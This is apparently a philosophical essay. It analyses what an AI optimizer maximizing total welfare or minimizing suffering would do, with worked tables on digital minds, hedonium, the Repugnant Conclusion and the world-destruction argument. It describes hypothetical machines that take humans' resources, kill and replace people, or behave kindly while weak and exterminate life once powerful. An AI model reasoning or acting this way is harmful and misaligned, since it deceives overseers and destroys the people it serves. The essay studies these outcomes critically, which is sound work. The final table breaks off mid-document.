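| Hedonic range | Minds with pleasures beyond any human's | The peak intensity of pleasure differs between minds |
| Cheap preferences | Machines that want easy things | Getting an easy thing makes a life go better |

A human gets full, and a rich person benefits less from each extra pound, which is why utilitarians usually favour spreading resources around. With digital minds, a maximizer can avoid these diminishing returns by starting another copy when one has had enough, so that the next unit of energy produces as much welfare as the last.

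Speed would let one digital mind absorb enormous resources, as Nozick's monster does, but would add little to the total amount of experience those resources produce. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind could conceivably fit many lifetimes into a few hours, as Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note. However, Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly double the hardware, up to speeds far beyond ours. On the same budget, ten minds at normal speed would then experience about as many months in total as one mind at ten times the speed.

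Extending one life immensely might even lower the total. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell points out that it would seem irrational to trade fifty guaranteed good years for an even chance of a hundred or instant death, even if nobody aged. He suggests that people can finish their main projects within a normal lifespan, so further years are only a minor bonus. If so, a maximizer would choose many lives of ordinary length over one immensely long one.

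The two hedonic routes rest on claims about evolution. Hunger, boredom and tolerance evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce. They also limit human pleasure, and Shulman and Bostrom think designers could leave them out. They also suggest that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating matters as much per second. Designers could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains, or stronger.

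Not everyone accepts that pleasure can be extended in this way. Center for Reducing Suffering's *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes some Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is already the limit of pleasure. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, suspects that every mind capable of pleasure has the same peak intensity, because it is hard to say what would make one mind's pleasure stronger than another's. A commenter replied that we could copy a human brain and make a series of changes, each designed to intensify its experiences. Mathers also worries that a mind that never tired of anything would get stuck repeating one pleasure. A hedonist could accept that, but someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods could not.

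Preferences that take few resources to satisfy are the easiest to engineer. A machine could want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want somebody to press a certain red button once. This route also depends least on consciousness, since we can attribute preferences to a system just because they help explain its behaviour. Philosophers dispute whether such preferences count, and some exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom answer that designers could use more respectable preferences, for love, knowledge or achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources.

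### A ratio of 120 to 1

To illustrate low living costs, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Ten minds for twelve months makes 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. If all these months are equally good, a budget that could support a million months of human life gives the following totals:

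| Share of energy given to humans | Human months | Digital months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 60,000,000 | 60,500,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 118,800,000 | 118,810,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 119,988,000 | 119,988,100 |
| 0% | 0 | 120,000,000 | 120,000,000 |

Giving digital minds the energy a human would use in a month adds 119 months to the total, and the gain is the same for the last human as for the first. A machine maximizing total welfare would choose the bottom row unless a human month were at least 120 times as good as a digital one, or humans did enough useful work to make up for the energy they use. Shulman and Bostrom agree that simple utilitarianism implies this.

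The figure of 120 is only a supposition. Mathers complains that the paper offers little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to sustain at all, apart from the falling price of hardware. But the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the ratio is above or below one. The machine would give everything to the digital minds at 1.01 to 1 and everything to humans at 0.99 to 1.

Mathers also argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two kinds of claim when they list copying as a route. If digital minds vastly outnumber humans, most welfare will probably be digital, but it doesn't follow that digital minds are any better at turning resources into welfare, individually or as a group. This is right, and the example supports it, because the whole ratio comes from the difference in the resources each mind needs to live. If a digital mind needed as many resources as a human, a maximizer would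 have no reason to prefer it, however fast it could be copied. But once the ratio is above one, copying lets the advantage grow as far as resources allow.

The table also shows that giving humans 0.01 per cent of the energy would lower total welfare by less than 0.01 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise along these lines, and think humans might find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything, because a digital economy would be so rich. Mathers notes that they don't explain how they get that percentage from a rich economy. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the compromise as a hedge against moral error and as a way to avoid conflict. Neither reason would apply to a machine that simply maximized total welfare. It would take the humans' 0.01 per cent as well, unless the people who wrote its objective had ruled that out.

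### Hedonium

This argument gives no reason to prefer minds like ours. If happy minds that use fewer resources are better, the one that uses the fewest is best, and a hedonist can keep removing features until only pleasure is left. The result is hedonium, matter arranged to yield the most pleasure per unit of energy. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay about whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient, along with "dolorium" for the arrangement that produces the most pain.

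*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) describes how an AI with a hedonistic goal might use its resources efficiently. It would first turn matter into the most efficient computers it could build, then use them to run minds in a state of euphoria. It would leave out any mental faculties that pleasure didn't require, perhaps including memory, language and the senses. It might simulate the remaining parts coarsely, look up the results of common computations in a table instead of repeating them, or have many minds share most of their machinery.

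We can't tell what hedonium would look like, because nobody knows how welfare depends on the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs as it gets bigger, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster, the best use is a few giant minds, which would be closer to Nozick's utility monster. It would be a surprising coincidence if human-sized minds were best. Many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers also seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious, which would make tiny minds more likely to be the best use.

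### Whether the machines would feel anything

This is feasible only if a computer can be conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. Their median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20 per cent chance that one will exist by 2030, and a 65 per cent chance that one will exist by 2100. These are opinions, and people who study digital minds probably take the idea more seriously than most. The forecasts are also about whether any conscious computer will exist, while the 120 to 1 example needs conscious computers that are cheaper to run than people.

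Caviola and Saad also list unusual views among the respondents, some of which would rule out super-beneficiaries or particular ways they could arise. One is that subjective experience is tied to brain waves, which AI systems lack. Another is that positive welfare doesn't exist, so nothing could produce a lot of it. A third is that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it, which would rule out super-beneficiaries with a wider hedonic range but not ones that need fewer resources to live.

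In *Against AI Welfare*, Dorsch and colleagues (2025) start from what we owe to living things. They argue that a being's claim to care should depend on its precariousness, meaning its need for constant exchange with its surroundings to rebuild its unstable parts. They think precariousness is easier to establish than whether a machine can suffer. Their guideline may well be good for people deciding whom to look after, but it would not restrain an optimizer whose objective counted pleasure wherever it occurred.

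If no computer can be conscious, a perfectly informed hedonistic optimizer would have no use for digital minds. A real one would have to rely on some test for consciousness, and we have no agreed test to give it. Bostrom's AI takes any shortcut that preserves pleasure "according to its definition of pleasure". If that definition were too broad, the machine could fill the world with circuits that feel nothing while its score reached the maximum. This would be a severe case of extremal Goodhart, and it would horrify a total utilitarian as much as anyone else. One expert view in the survey suggests the mistake could be hard to detect. If experience has no physical effects, a digital mind might not report its own experiences, and a machine with no experiences could presumably claim to have them as fluently as a conscious one.

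Doubts about machine consciousness count strongly against the claim that an optimizer would create a real utility monster, but much less against the claim that it would give our resources to machines. They count even less if the objective is to satisfy preferences, whether or not the beings that have them are conscious.

### What a maximizer would settle on

Nozick's monster probably doesn't yield the most pleasure possible, even if it is feasible. It is a single creature with a maw and presumably a body, and a maximizer could get more pleasure from the same energy by leaving those out. Hedonium is by definition the maximum for a pleasure-maximizing machine, so predicting that such a machine would aim for it is almost a tautology. The substantive prediction is that hedonium contains nothing we would recognize as a human life, which is plausible because so much of a human brain and body does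 things other than produce pleasure.

The best outcome also depends on the moral theory. A machine maximizing satisfied preferences would do better with minds whose desires are easily met, such as a desire that fourteen stars exist. One maximizing friendship and knowledge might build minds with more of both than any human. In each case humans are an inefficient use of resources, which was already the troubling part of Nozick's case.

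It is harder to say whether a search would find hedonium. According to *illusionists should try to build hedonium*, nobody has built any, tried to, or drawn up a blueprint. Knutsson notes that Shulman's comparison of pleasure and pain leaves out the cost of producing the optimized hardware and software. This cost could be high enough to make a cruder design the better choice.

But a search could displace us without finding hedonium. It would only need a digital mind that used slightly less energy than a human and scored as well on the optimizer's test. It could then remove unnecessary faculties one at a time, keeping each change that saved energy without lowering the score. Such step-by-step improvements are easy to search for, unlike an exotic design with no promising intermediate steps. The difficult step is making a conscious machine in the first place.

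### Whether the beings would deserve it

Some people who expect a happiness-maximizing AI to fill the universe with hedonium think this would be good, according to a page on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality. Chappell makes a more careful case that a utility monster's claims could be just. He imagines a monster that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. If nobody owns a pile of resources, it seems quite right to give the monster all of it. He admits the case is less clear if we have to take resources from people who already own them, though he thinks a utilitarian could still defend doing so.

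Chappell suspects that people recoil from Nozick's version because they can't imagine unlimited happiness, so they picture a creature that is already well off and wants a little more. Starving everyone for that creature would be wrong by utilitarian standards too. He also thinks the objection specific to the monster is that one individual should not outweigh everybody else. That objection doesn't apply to a crowd of digital minds that each need a little energy to stay alive, and many people would find their claims harder to dismiss than a glutton's.

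Shulman and Bostrom argue that the problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. A government might pay everyone an equal basic income. If digital minds have the same moral status as humans and multiply quickly, the payment will fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spends the money where it does the most good, it will buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Equal votes would give the digital majority control of the tax system. To avoid these outcomes, a society would have to favour humans over beings with equal status and greater need, or restrict digital minds' freedom to reproduce.

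Mathers makes a good case that a state could pay humans a larger basic income than digital minds, since many countries already pay disability benefits to people who need more to live on, and few people call that unfair discrimination. On reproduction, Shulman and Bostrom themselves argue that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, we would soon restrict how many each person could have, so similar limits on digital minds need not be unjust. These replies would help a society that was trying to be fair to both groups, but they don't apply to a machine that only adds up welfare.

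We could also change what the machine adds up. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, argues that if we judge acts by their consequences, every existing theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone implies that we should give everything to the AI systems. He proposes that extra welfare should count for less when it goes to a group that already has a lot. Suppose the value of an outcome is the square root of total human welfare plus the square root of total digital welfare. At 120 to 1, the best allocation then gives humans 1/121 of the resources, or about 0.8 per cent. With logarithms instead of square roots, humans get half.

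## The Repugnant Conclusion under limited resources

Nozick's monster is a single creature that raises the total by gaining a great deal. A maximizer could also raise the total by creating many creatures that each gain very little. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, calls the resulting world another utility monster.

Parfit describes a series of worlds, each with more people than the last and a lower quality of life. In world A, ten billion people have excellent lives. In world Z, an enormous population have lives barely worth living. Parfit asks us to picture these lives as drab, with no suffering and only "muzak and potatoes", though lives that mix ecstasy and agony in almost equal parts might also be barely worth living. If Z is large enough, it contains more happiness than A, just as a huge number of bottles with one drop of milk in each may hold more than a few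 full ones. Total utilitarianism therefore ranks Z above A. The Repugnant Conclusion is that for any large and very happy population, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

Total utilitarianism implies that Z is the best world in the series. But Parfit says that, given the limits to the world's resources, nobody could produce the greatest sum of happiness by creating an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. Economists assume that resources do the most good for the worst off, which seems to imply that they would do the most good of all if everyone's life were barely worth living. Parfit replies in a note that each life uses up many resources just to reach the level at which it starts to be worth living, and those resources add nothing to the sum of happiness.

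### Dividing a fixed budget

A short calculation supports him. Suppose a machine controls R units of resources and divides them equally among N similar people, so that each gets r = R/N and has welfare u(r). Total welfare is N·u(r), which equals R·u(r)/r because N = R/r. Since R is fixed, the machine maximizes the total by choosing the share r at which u(r)/r, the welfare produced per unit of resources, is highest.

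A life is neutral when u(r) is zero. If even a neutral life needs some resources, a fixed budget can support only a limited number of people at that level, and each adds nothing to the total. The total therefore falls towards zero as lives get closer to neutral, so a maximizer would always stop before lives became neutral.

Where it stops depends on the curve. An online essay, *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, uses a logarithm, because people's reports of their own happiness rise roughly with the logarithm of their income, both between countries and within them. Let one unit support a neutral life, so that u = ln r, and let R be 100:

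| People | Share of each | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.61 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 23.0 |
| 37 | 2.70 | 0.99 | 36.8 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The slope of (ln r)/r is (1 − ln r)/r², which is zero when ln r = 1. The best share is therefore e, about 2.72 units, and the best population is 100/e, or about 37. The essay attributes the exact constant to an arbitrary choice of logarithm base, but a commenter corrected this. On any logarithmic curve, the best share is about 2.7 times what a neutral life needs, however large the budget.

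We can also see this by adding one person at a time. A newcomer at the current standard of living adds ln r to total welfare. The others give up r units to provide for him, and each unit was worth about 1/r to whoever had it, so together they lose about 1. Adding people therefore raises the total as long as each person's welfare is above 1. The newcomer gains about 2.3 when there are ten people but only 0.01 when there are 99, while the others lose about 1 in both cases.

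A machine that fell slightly short of the maximum would not end up in Z either. Any population between 25 and 50 gives a total within 6 per cent of the maximum, and at 50 each person still has twice what a neutral life needs. The maximum is also easy to find because the total has a single peak, so a machine that tried adding or removing one person at a time would reach 37 from either direction.

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) reaches a similar result with a graph of average welfare against population. Total welfare is the area of the rectangle between the axes and a point on the curve. If crowding eventually pulls the average down towards zero, total welfare peaks well before the average gets there. Huemer says that only detailed empirical research could establish the curve's exact shape, but on any plausible view of population growth he doesn't expect total utilitarianism to recommend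 "cramped apartments and daily gruel".

### The extra resources in Z

With 100 units of resources, the crowded world of 99 people scores far below the world of ten. Z can beat A only if it has much more to live on. Schmidt (2020), in *Resources and the acceptability of the Repugnant Conclusion*, thinks that philosophers have mostly overlooked this. The logarithmic model shows how large the difference is:

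| World | Resources | People | Share of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10 | 23.0 |
| Z | 2,424 | 2,400 | 1.01 | 23.9 |
| A's population with Z's resources | 2,424 | 10 | 242.4 | 54.9 |
| Best use of Z's resources | 2,424 | 892 | 2.72 | 891.7 |

Total utilitarianism ranks Z above A here, as Parfit says it must, but Z needs 24 times the resources and produces less than 3 per cent of the welfare those resources could produce. If people are right to think A is better than Z, this ranking is wrong. But a machine that could create Z, and could use the same resources in any way, would choose the option in the last row instead.

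Parfit's argument for the conclusion adds resources in the same way. He starts with A and adds a second group of people, on a continent nobody has yet reached, whose lives are worth living but less good. This world, A+, doesn't seem worse than A, since the newcomers harm nobody. Making the two groups' standards of living equal, at a level above the average in A+, then seems an improvement. The result is a larger population in which everyone is worse off than people were in A, and repeating the steps leads to Z. *The Mere Cable Channel Addition Paradox*, a dialogue, objects that the newcomers need resources to live on. The step from A to A+ therefore adds a continent as well as people, and filling that continent with poor people may be better than leaving it empty but still not the best use of it.

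Schmidt believes this also explains why Z seems repugnant. He imagines someone who could save both of a stranger's arms but saves only one, and uses the spare minute to trim his nails. That would be a terrible choice, but saving one arm would be best if there were only enough medical supplies for one. He thinks people notice how badly Z uses its resources and wrongly conclude that it must be worse than A. This may be part of the explanation, but Parfit's comparison includes only A and Z, and most readers still prefer A. In a comment on *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, one enthusiast for the resource argument admitted that most people he had talked to did not think it settled the matter.

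### When Z returns

The result depends heavily on what happens to welfare when people have very little. Suppose u = ln(1 + r), so that a person with nothing at all has a neutral life. Nobody now uses up resources just to reach neutral, and the total from 100 units keeps rising with the population:

| People | Share of each | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.40 | 24.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.69 | 69.3 |
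| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 95.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.5 |

The total approaches 100 but never reaches it, so no population size is best, and a maximizer would keep adding people until something else stopped it. The optimization therefore leads to Z. The case for adding people is even stronger with a square-root curve, which also starts from zero, because the total then grows without limit.

For people who live comfortably, the two logarithmic curves give almost the same values. At a share of 10 they give 2.30 and 2.40, and at 100 they give 4.61 and 4.62. Surveys of reasonably well-off people could therefore fit both equally well, yet a machine using one curve would stop adding people at 37 while a machine using the other would never stop, which is another example of the risk of extremal Goodhart.

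Schmidt points out that a person with no resources starves, so the second curve can't be right for humans. The first curve avoids Z because the first few resources a person gets achieve very little, and its negative values aren't essential. A commenter on the essay offered u = e^(−1/r), which is above zero for any positive share but extremely small at first. Welfare per unit of resources then peaks at a share of 1, so Z still isn't optimal.

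Z can also return if additional people bring resources with them. Suppose N people share N + √N units equally, and each person's welfare is again u = ln r. A hundred people then have 1.1 units each and a total welfare of 9.5, while a million people have 1.001 units each and a total welfare of 999.5. As N grows, total welfare increases without limit and each life gets closer to neutral.

How much people must bring is easy to work out. Suppose the machine has 100 units to begin with and each person adds a fixed amount, through work or in some other way:

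| Each person adds | Best population | Share of each | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 2.16 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 173 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| 1 | No limit | Falls towards 1 | Falls towards 0 |
| 2 | No limit | Falls towards 2 | Falls towards 0.69 |

The best population is Z again when each person adds about as much as a neutral life requires. If people add less, the best population has a limited size. If they add a good deal more, it still grows without limit, but everyone has a life clearly better than neutral. The row for 1 gives the same totals as the curve ln(1 + r), because a person who brings the first unit he needs is in the same position as one who never needed it.

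People do contribute resources today. Ord (2014) argues in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* that population ethics often concentrates on the downsides of population growth and ignores the benefits of having more people. But a machine that could farm, build and do research with fewer resources than humans would gain little from human labour, so this case would belong near the top of the table. A commenter on the logarithm essay suggested that even if machines did all the work, people could still provide friendship, and a close friend might contribute more to a life than the food that sustains it. If friendship counted like any other resource and each person provided at least one unit of it, the best population would be the largest that could physically survive.

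*The Mere Cable Channel Addition Paradox* concedes that Z, or something close to it, may also return when new people and new resources come as a "package deal". A commenter on it described a button that creates one unit of resources and a million people who just get by on it. A total utilitarian would press the button as often as possible if that were the only way to get the resources. A powerful machine would seldom face such a choice, since it could usually take the resources and decide separately whom to support with them.

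### A population of mice

So far the machine could create only humans. Each kind of being has its own curve and its own highest value of u(r)/r, so if the machine could create other kinds, it would use the budget on whichever kind had the highest value. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, calls this the "efficiency of welfare production". The same comparison favoured digital lives that need few resources over human ones, but O'Brien applies it to animals that already exist.

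O'Brien uses mice as his example. A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so the food for one human would feed 600 mice. Even if a human enjoyed a meal 100 times as much as a mouse did, feeding mice would produce six times as much pleasure. For welfare in general, O'Brien assumes that a mouse's best and worst experiences are a quarter as intense as a human's. Counting only food, mice would then be 150 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare.

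The quarter is a guess. The research organization Rethink Priorities had put the range of experience for pigs at a little over half the human range and for chickens at a third, but had not estimated it for mice. Besides food, the mice would need housing and care, which O'Brien suggests intelligent machines could provide. The margin is 150 to 1, so the comparison would still favor mice even if his estimate were badly wrong.

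Defenders of total utilitarianism have several reasons to think that nobody will ever have to create a human Z, and O'Brien argues that most of them don't apply to mice:

- Huemer argues that human welfare would fall too far as the population grew. Mice need so little that a vast number could live well.
- The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö says that Z's population is merely imaginable. If people in Z have lives a hundredth as good as those of ten billion people in A, Z needs more than a trillion people. Of 65 published estimates of how many people the Earth can support, only one goes as high as a trillion. But farmers already raise between 250 and 600 billion crustaceans a year, though not happy ones.
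- Governments would have to control human reproduction for ever, which would be oppressive and probably impossible. People have bred mice in captivity for a long time.

O'Brien grants that humans are very unlikely to agree to such a project. Their refusal would stop a government, but not a machine with the superpower Muehlhauser and Helm imagine.

O'Brien calls this world animal-Z. A mouse also uses up resources just to reach neutral welfare, so a maximizer would stop adding mice while they were still well above neutral. O'Brien allows that the best mouse population might be a smaller, happier one. Each mouse adds little to the total mainly because it lives for about two years. On O'Brien's figures, a mouse's whole life contains about 1/160 of the welfare in a human's. Anyone who dislikes Z because nobody in it has a life of great value will dislike this world too, and this world might really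 have the highest total welfare possible.

Which species produces welfare most efficiently depends on the theory of welfare. If reading philosophy or hearing great music adds thousands of times more to a life than a mouse's pleasures do, humans are the most efficient. An optimizer would then create as many people as possible and have them spend their lives on the higher pleasures that need the fewest resources, such as listening to recordings of Mozart. O'Brien finds both this world and one full of mice unappealing, partly because neither has room for wilderness or for more than a few other species.

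### What feasibility cannot settle

Most philosophers would say that none of this answers the objection to total utilitarianism. Parfit regarded Z as only technically impossible, because it would be possible if the facts about resources were different. A utilitarian who says that Z would be best, but that fortunately we lack the resources for it, should by his own theory regret that we lack them. Z still counts against the theory, at least for conceivabilists.

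A commenter on the logarithm essay added that a theory which gives wrong answers to questions we never face probably gives wrong answers to some that we do. For example, if ten people in the model have 10 units each, the machine would increase the population to 37 and cut each person's share by 73 per cent. Someone who rejects Z because they think more people can't make up for worse lives should object to this too, though probably less strongly. The machine wouldn't choose Z, but the rate at which the theory trades quality of life for more people would still affect its choice.

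A theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion, however, without recommending a huge population of barely happy people when resources are fixed. *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* describes a theory that values a world at its average happiness multiplied by the logarithm of its population. This theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, since a large enough population can always make up for a low average. But if each person's happiness is the logarithm of their resources (u = ln r) and there are 100 units to share, its best world is A, which has exactly ten people with 10 units each. It would take about 10^231 people with 1.01 units each to outweigh A, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Two theories can both rank some Z above A and still recommend very different uses of the same budget.

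Huemer thinks the critics are wrong about Z. He asks us to compare three worlds:

| World | Population and welfare | Total, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 |

A+ seems better than A, because it is better for everyone in A and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same population with more welfare, shared more equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Anyone who denies this has to reject one of those steps, and Huemer argues that rival theories that do so have very implausible implications. If we rank outcomes by average welfare, for example, adding one unhappy person can be better than adding many slightly happy ones, because the larger group lowers the average more.

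He also gives reasons to distrust the feeling that Z is worse. We may be asking which world we would rather live in, which ignores how many people get to live. We can't picture the difference between a million people and a billion. And we underestimate what small amounts add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, while most people would guess less than a hundred feet.

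These are good reasons to be less confident in the judgement, but they may not be enough to reverse it. Schmidt, who agrees with Huemer's conclusion, observes that many people still find it repugnant after hearing about the biases. If Huemer is right, Z really is better than A, and a machine that created Z when nothing better was feasible would be doing the right thing.

### How good is a life at the maximum?

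At the maximum of the logarithmic model, each person has about 2.7 times the resources a neutral life needs. Whether that is a good life depends on where neutral lies, which the model doesn't determine. If a life is neutral on $2 a day, the machine would give everyone $5.44 a day, which most readers would consider severe poverty. If it is neutral on $20 a day, everyone would get about $54. Huemer reports that Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg suggest even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives only barely worth living. If so, 2.7 times neutral would be luxurious, but Z would then be full of people who live much as the privileged do now.

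Because the best share per person doesn't depend on R, a machine that doubled its resources would double the population and leave everyone's standard of living unchanged. A civilization with a whole galaxy's resources would still give each person 2.7 times the neutral share. The machine would also have no special reason to keep the people who were alive when it started if others could turn the same resources into more welfare.

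The machine also needs an accurate neutral level. Huemer doubts that we can reliably tell a slightly good life from a neutral or slightly bad one, and even a small mistake would be serious. Suppose the designers set neutral at $2 a day when it is really $5.44. The machine would give everyone $5.44, so its enormous population would have neutral lives. If the designers set neutral at $1, everyone would get $2.72, and all their lives would be worse than no life at all.

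## Ending suffering by ending life

The only goal in strict negative utilitarianism is to minimize suffering, whereas total utilitarianism also counts happiness. Karl Popper suggested the idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), partly because he feared that rulers who tried to maximize happiness would become tyrants. He wanted "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all".

R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) with a case in which a ruler has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people now alive are certain to suffer somewhat before they die of natural causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian ruler would therefore have a duty to use it, though most of us would call the act wicked. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had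 published a similar argument in 1955, against his own view that goods cannot make up for some evils.

Popper also held two other principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", which the ruler presumably violates. Smart thought they would not help. A negative utilitarian normally opposes tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, but no one would be left to suffer after the weapon goes off. If the two principles are instead independent of the duty to reduce suffering, they conflict with it, and Smart thought anyone who took that duty seriously would override them.

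### A score that nothing can beat

Unlike with the utility monster and the Repugnant Conclusion, where some other use of the same resources usually scored higher, no outcome can score higher than a world without sentient beings if the objective is to minimize suffering. If S is the total amount of suffering, the objective is −S. Since S is never negative, the highest possible score is zero, which is the score of a world without sentient beings.

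A world full of people who never suffer also scores zero, so negative utilitarianism is indifferent between this paradise and an empty planet. But a real optimizer would seldom face an exact tie, because people would suffer while the paradise was being built, and those able to suffer might do so again. Knutsson describes a version of the case, which he credits to David Pearce, in which the world is already a paradise except for some suffering that may be mild and brief. Strict negative utilitarianism still implies that it would be right to kill everyone instantly and painlessly.

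Whether a search would find the empty world depends on how it proceeds. Smart also discussed ordinary murder. On negative utilitarian grounds a painless killing benefits the victim, but friends grieve, dependants lose an income, and a society without a rule against murder might become chaotic. Suppose ten people each have 4 units of suffering ahead of them, and each death adds 1 unit of grief to every survivor:

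| Deaths | Survivors | Suffering of each survivor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 0 |

An optimizer that considered one death at a time would stop before the first, because that death makes things worse, but one that compared whole plans would choose the last row. The optimizer has to count grief because grief is suffering, even if mourning is irrational by negative utilitarian standards, as Smart claimed.

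### Power and the risk of failure

*From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) reviews several replies to Smart, two of which concern feasibility. Pearce argues that nobody could plan and carry out the extinction of all sentient life without causing immense distress. Clark Wolf argues that a policy of killing the most miserable would frighten everyone else.

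The strength of these replies depends on the agent's power. Let S be the suffering that will occur if the agent does nothing, H the extra suffering that a failed attempt would cause, and p the chance of success. The expected suffering from an attempt is (1 − p)(S + H), which is less than S only if p is greater than H/(S + H). The chance of success must therefore be above 50 per cent if failure would double the suffering in the world, and above 90 per cent if failure would multiply it by ten.

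A human with ordinary means has almost no chance of ending all life, and a failed attempt would leave survivors injured, bereaved and afraid. It could also make societies more ruthless for generations, and it would end any peaceful work the agent might have done. If that work would have prevented a tenth of all suffering, the chance of success needed to justify an attempt rises from 50 to 55 per cent. So strict negative utilitarians have good reason to fund pain relief rather than pursue doomsday weapons.

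For an agent of overwhelming power, p is close to 1 and the condition holds for almost any H. Pearce's objection also no longer applies, because a machine that planned in secret and acted in an instant would distress nobody. An agent with this objective would therefore do best by being kind while it is weak and exterminating life once it is strong, so years of gentle behaviour by a weak machine would be little evidence of what it would do with more power.

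Harry Acton and John Watkins, two of Popper's defenders, replied that reducing suffering is different from eliminating it. J. J. C. Smart answered that this was like denying that zero is a number. Popper's word "avoidable" doesn't help much either, because how much suffering an agent can avoid depends on its power, and Smart's ruler can avoid all of it.

Tabatabaei thinks people do move gradually from reducing suffering to eliminating those who suffer. He cites the Jonestown and Heaven's Gate communities, which progressively cut their ties with ordinary life before their members died in mass suicides. These cases show that people can come to see death as a relief, but they are weak evidence about machines, because for an optimizer with the objective of reducing suffering, the empty world would be the best option from the start.

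### Suffering that would remain

An empty Earth might not stay empty, and it is not the whole universe. Knutsson collects reasons why even a negative utilitarian might want humanity to survive:

- If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which lead terrible lives, and nobody would be left to help them.
- If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again.
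- Humans might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or settle regions that crueller aliens would otherwise take.

On the other side, he says that humans might spread suffering through space instead of reducing it. According to Tabatabaei, critics of the second point reply that a few million years without suffering would still be an improvement.

These replies work best against Smart's ruler, who presumably dies with everyone else. But a machine with no feelings could kill every sentient being on Earth, survive to prevent new ones from evolving, and then travel to other planets to do the same. Humans would be worth keeping alive only if they could do some of this work better than the machine, and an overwhelmingly powerful agent would hardly need their help.

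The need to cooperate restrains an agent for a similar reason, but only while others can help or hinder it. Knutsson says that negative and traditional utilitarians both have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who hold other values. Someone who wants less suffering can find many allies for preventing torture, but will lose them by threatening to kill everyone. A machine that nobody could stop would not need those allies.

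One argument for restraint might apply even to that machine. Knutsson describes the view that our choices are evidence about what similar agents do in similar situations. If the universe is very large, it may contain many such agents with other goals. A machine that ignores everyone else's values should then expect more of those agents to ignore its own, which could mean more suffering in distant places. This reason for mercy is consistent but speculative, because it depends on how many such agents exist, how similar they are, and whether the machine reasons this way.

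Utilitarians often say that people should follow ordinary moral rules because trying to calculate the consequences of each act leads to worse results. Knutsson replies that this advice doesn't change which act is right. It also allows exceptions, and a choice that affects everyone alive is an obvious candidate. A machine with an explicit objective would be even harder to restrain this way, since it ranks options directly by their consequences.

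### Killing people and replacing them

Many philosophers who use Smart's argument prefer traditional utilitarianism, on which a world's value is its happiness minus its suffering. Knutsson argues that this view is just as open to this kind of argument. In a case he calls *Suboptimal Earth*, someone can kill everyone and create new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total welfare would be greater, perhaps only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Dale Jamieson discussed a similar argument in 1984, but philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while they still cite Smart's.

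Suppose a powerful agent has four options:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the world as it is | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create happier beings | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Alter everyone so that nobody can suffer | 90 | 0 | 90 |

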